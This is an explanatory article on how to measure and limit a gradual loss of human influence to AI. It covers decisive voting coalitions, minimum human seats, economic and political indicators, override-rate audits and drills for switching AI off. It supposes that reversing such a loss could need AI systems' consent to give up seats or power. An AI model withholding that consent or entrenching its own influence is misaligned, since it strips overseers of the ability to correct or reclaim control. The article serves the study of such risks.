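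Majority voting avoids this because members 1, 2 and 3 are decisive together, as are members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3 alone is not. However, majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did with the clinic, library and park, and that cycle gave the assistant its power.

A single minimal coalition is not always a bad sign. A five-person jury that must be unanimous has only one, which contains everybody. Interpreting the count therefore requires knowing the coalition's size and members. A human dictator would also be a single minimal coalition, so reaching the end state does not necessarily mean that AI is in charge.

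### Minimum levels of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The right minimum depends on the voting rule. In the five-seat committee, three human seats are enough to pass a motion by majority. If motions needed four votes, any two people could block one, but all three would still need an AI system's vote to pass one.

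A minimum achieves little if the people only approve what AI recommends. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell argues for "strategic friction", which keeps people involved at set steps. For example, an official might have to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Boudreaux similarly sets out ideas before asking a model anything.

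### Economic indicators

Most influence can't be counted the way votes can, so Kulveit and colleagues propose indirect indicators. For the economy, they suggest tracking the labour share, AI's share of output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

The labour share has the longest data series and is at a record low, but it measures income, not control. AI's share of output is harder to find because no line in the US national accounts identifies AI's economic impact, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they put "AI GDP", the output of the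 AI sector treated as an economy of its own, at about $250 billion in 2025, equivalent to less than 1% of American output.

Their quality-adjusted measure of AI GDP grew by roughly 2,600% a year. Much of this growth came from falling prices, since they estimate that each year a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI output as the year before. But a company that pays a sixteenth as much for the same answers has not given AI 16 times as much influence, and AI GDP also doesn't show who directs the AI systems.

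Data on spending by AI agents are only beginning to appear. Visa reports that x402, a system that lets programs pay each other, handled about $15 million in 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 14 cents each. That total excludes payments agents make with ordinary cards. A full count would be difficult because, according to Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index*, only 23% of merchants can distinguish AI-driven traffic from human traffic. Visa says the vast majority of shopping agents still keep a person involved.

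Nobody has good figures on how much influence people retain over major company decisions. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of American businesses said they used AI in the second quarter of 2026, but this counts a firm that uses AI to tidy emails the same as one that lets it choose suppliers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer by examining what users allow agents to do. Anthropic found that a person was involved in 73% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface, and judged 0.8% of actions irreversible.

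The same study shows how such figures can mislead. New users of Anthropic's programming agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic found that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped approving every step and were watching for trouble instead, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean they had lost control.

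Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A low override rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking. An auditor could find out which by slipping 100 recommendations known to be wrong into an official's work. The official is supervising the system if they reject 90 of them, but not if they reject 5.

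### Cultural and political indicators

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI creates and how much people interact with AI. The amount AI writes can be a poor guide to how much of it people read. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new web articles, but a much smaller share of those that ranked well in Google searches. A count of AI-written articles would also miss any argument that a human author took from a chatbot.

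AI's role in choosing what people see may matter more. Visa's shopping index found that 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. They still made the choice, but AI helped determine which products they considered.

The suggested indicators for the state include democratic participation, the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in law and policymaking. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites a finding by V-Dem, a research institute, that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. Most of this decline began before AI agents existed, so it is weak evidence of their effects. Legislative complexity is also an ambiguous indicator. America's 2010 health reform law already ran to about 900 pages, and AI could make a law of that length easier for voters to understand.

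FedScoop reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, almost 70% more than in 2024. This count doesn't measure how much influence people retain, because a translation tool and a system that screens benefit claims can each count as one use. Specific examples are more informative. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration's AI policy, says agencies use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules, which could affect what officials read. It also says the Department of Transportation is considering whether some AI decisions need human oversight.

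### Whether people could take a function back

A loss of influence is much less serious if people can reverse it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might not be able to. Reversing the loss might require AI systems to agree to give up power, people might no longer have the skills to do it, and removing AI from many institutions at once might cost too much.

The first obstacle can appear suddenly. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, models groups that vote on whether to replace their own voting rule, and calls a rule *self-maintaining* if no alternative could win such a vote. In the five-seat committee, while AI holds two seats, the three people can vote to take one back. Giving AI a third seat is a change of the same size as each of the first two, but people then need an AI system's consent to take back any of the three.

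Skills disappear more slowly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people who forget what they don't practise and need existing ability to learn more, and finds a critical threshold for irreversible dependence. As a simpler example of why delay matters, suppose 1,000 people can run a power grid by hand, and 15% leave each year without being replaced. After 10 years 197 remain, and after 20 years only 39. If each can then train one newcomer a year and nobody else leaves, restoring the full workforce takes three years in the first case and five in the second, but after the last expert leaves, nobody can train newcomers.

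The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015 because of fears that an attacker could disable satellite navigation. The Academy could restart the teaching fairly easily because the Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. One way would be to switch off the AI for a week. If a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week and its 50 officials can each handle 40, they would process 2,000 and leave a backlog of 8,000. The office could deal with emergencies but could not return to processing every claim by hand.

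Such a drill should also check who has the legal authority to switch the system off permanently, and whether the organisation could afford to. One hospital might pass a drill by borrowing staff from another, but it couldn't do that if every hospital had to work without AI at the same time. A company might have the skills to work without AI but still lose its customers to automated rivals if it did so.

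### When delegation expresses influence

People can delegate a task without losing influence. Someone who hires an accountant still controls their money, and Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his agency by letting him build apps and simulations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a mayor who lets AI time the traffic lights can still decide to close the town centre to cars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats delegation as compatible with influence if people keep real decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

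Counting human seats can exaggerate how much influence people have lost. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes AI political proxies that could learn a person's views. If five residents each sent such a proxy to the committee, all ten minimal coalitions would consist entirely of AIs. Yet the committee might follow the residents' wishes more closely than five human councillors who approved whatever their software recommended.

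A more direct test is whether outcomes change when people's wishes do. Suppose the residents tell their proxies to favour care for the elderly over roads, and researchers run 100 trial budgets. If money shifts towards care in 90 of them, the residents have real influence over spending, but if it does so in only 5, their proxies give them little influence.

This test would not show whether the proxies had shaped the residents' wishes, for instance by choosing which facts to tell them. A resident's freedom to replace a proxy also helps little if every alternative runs on the same model. Boudreaux warns that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could leave no human really deciding anything. The objection is therefore convincing for a single task that a person can take back, but much less so when everyone has delegated to the same few systems and nobody can do the work without them.
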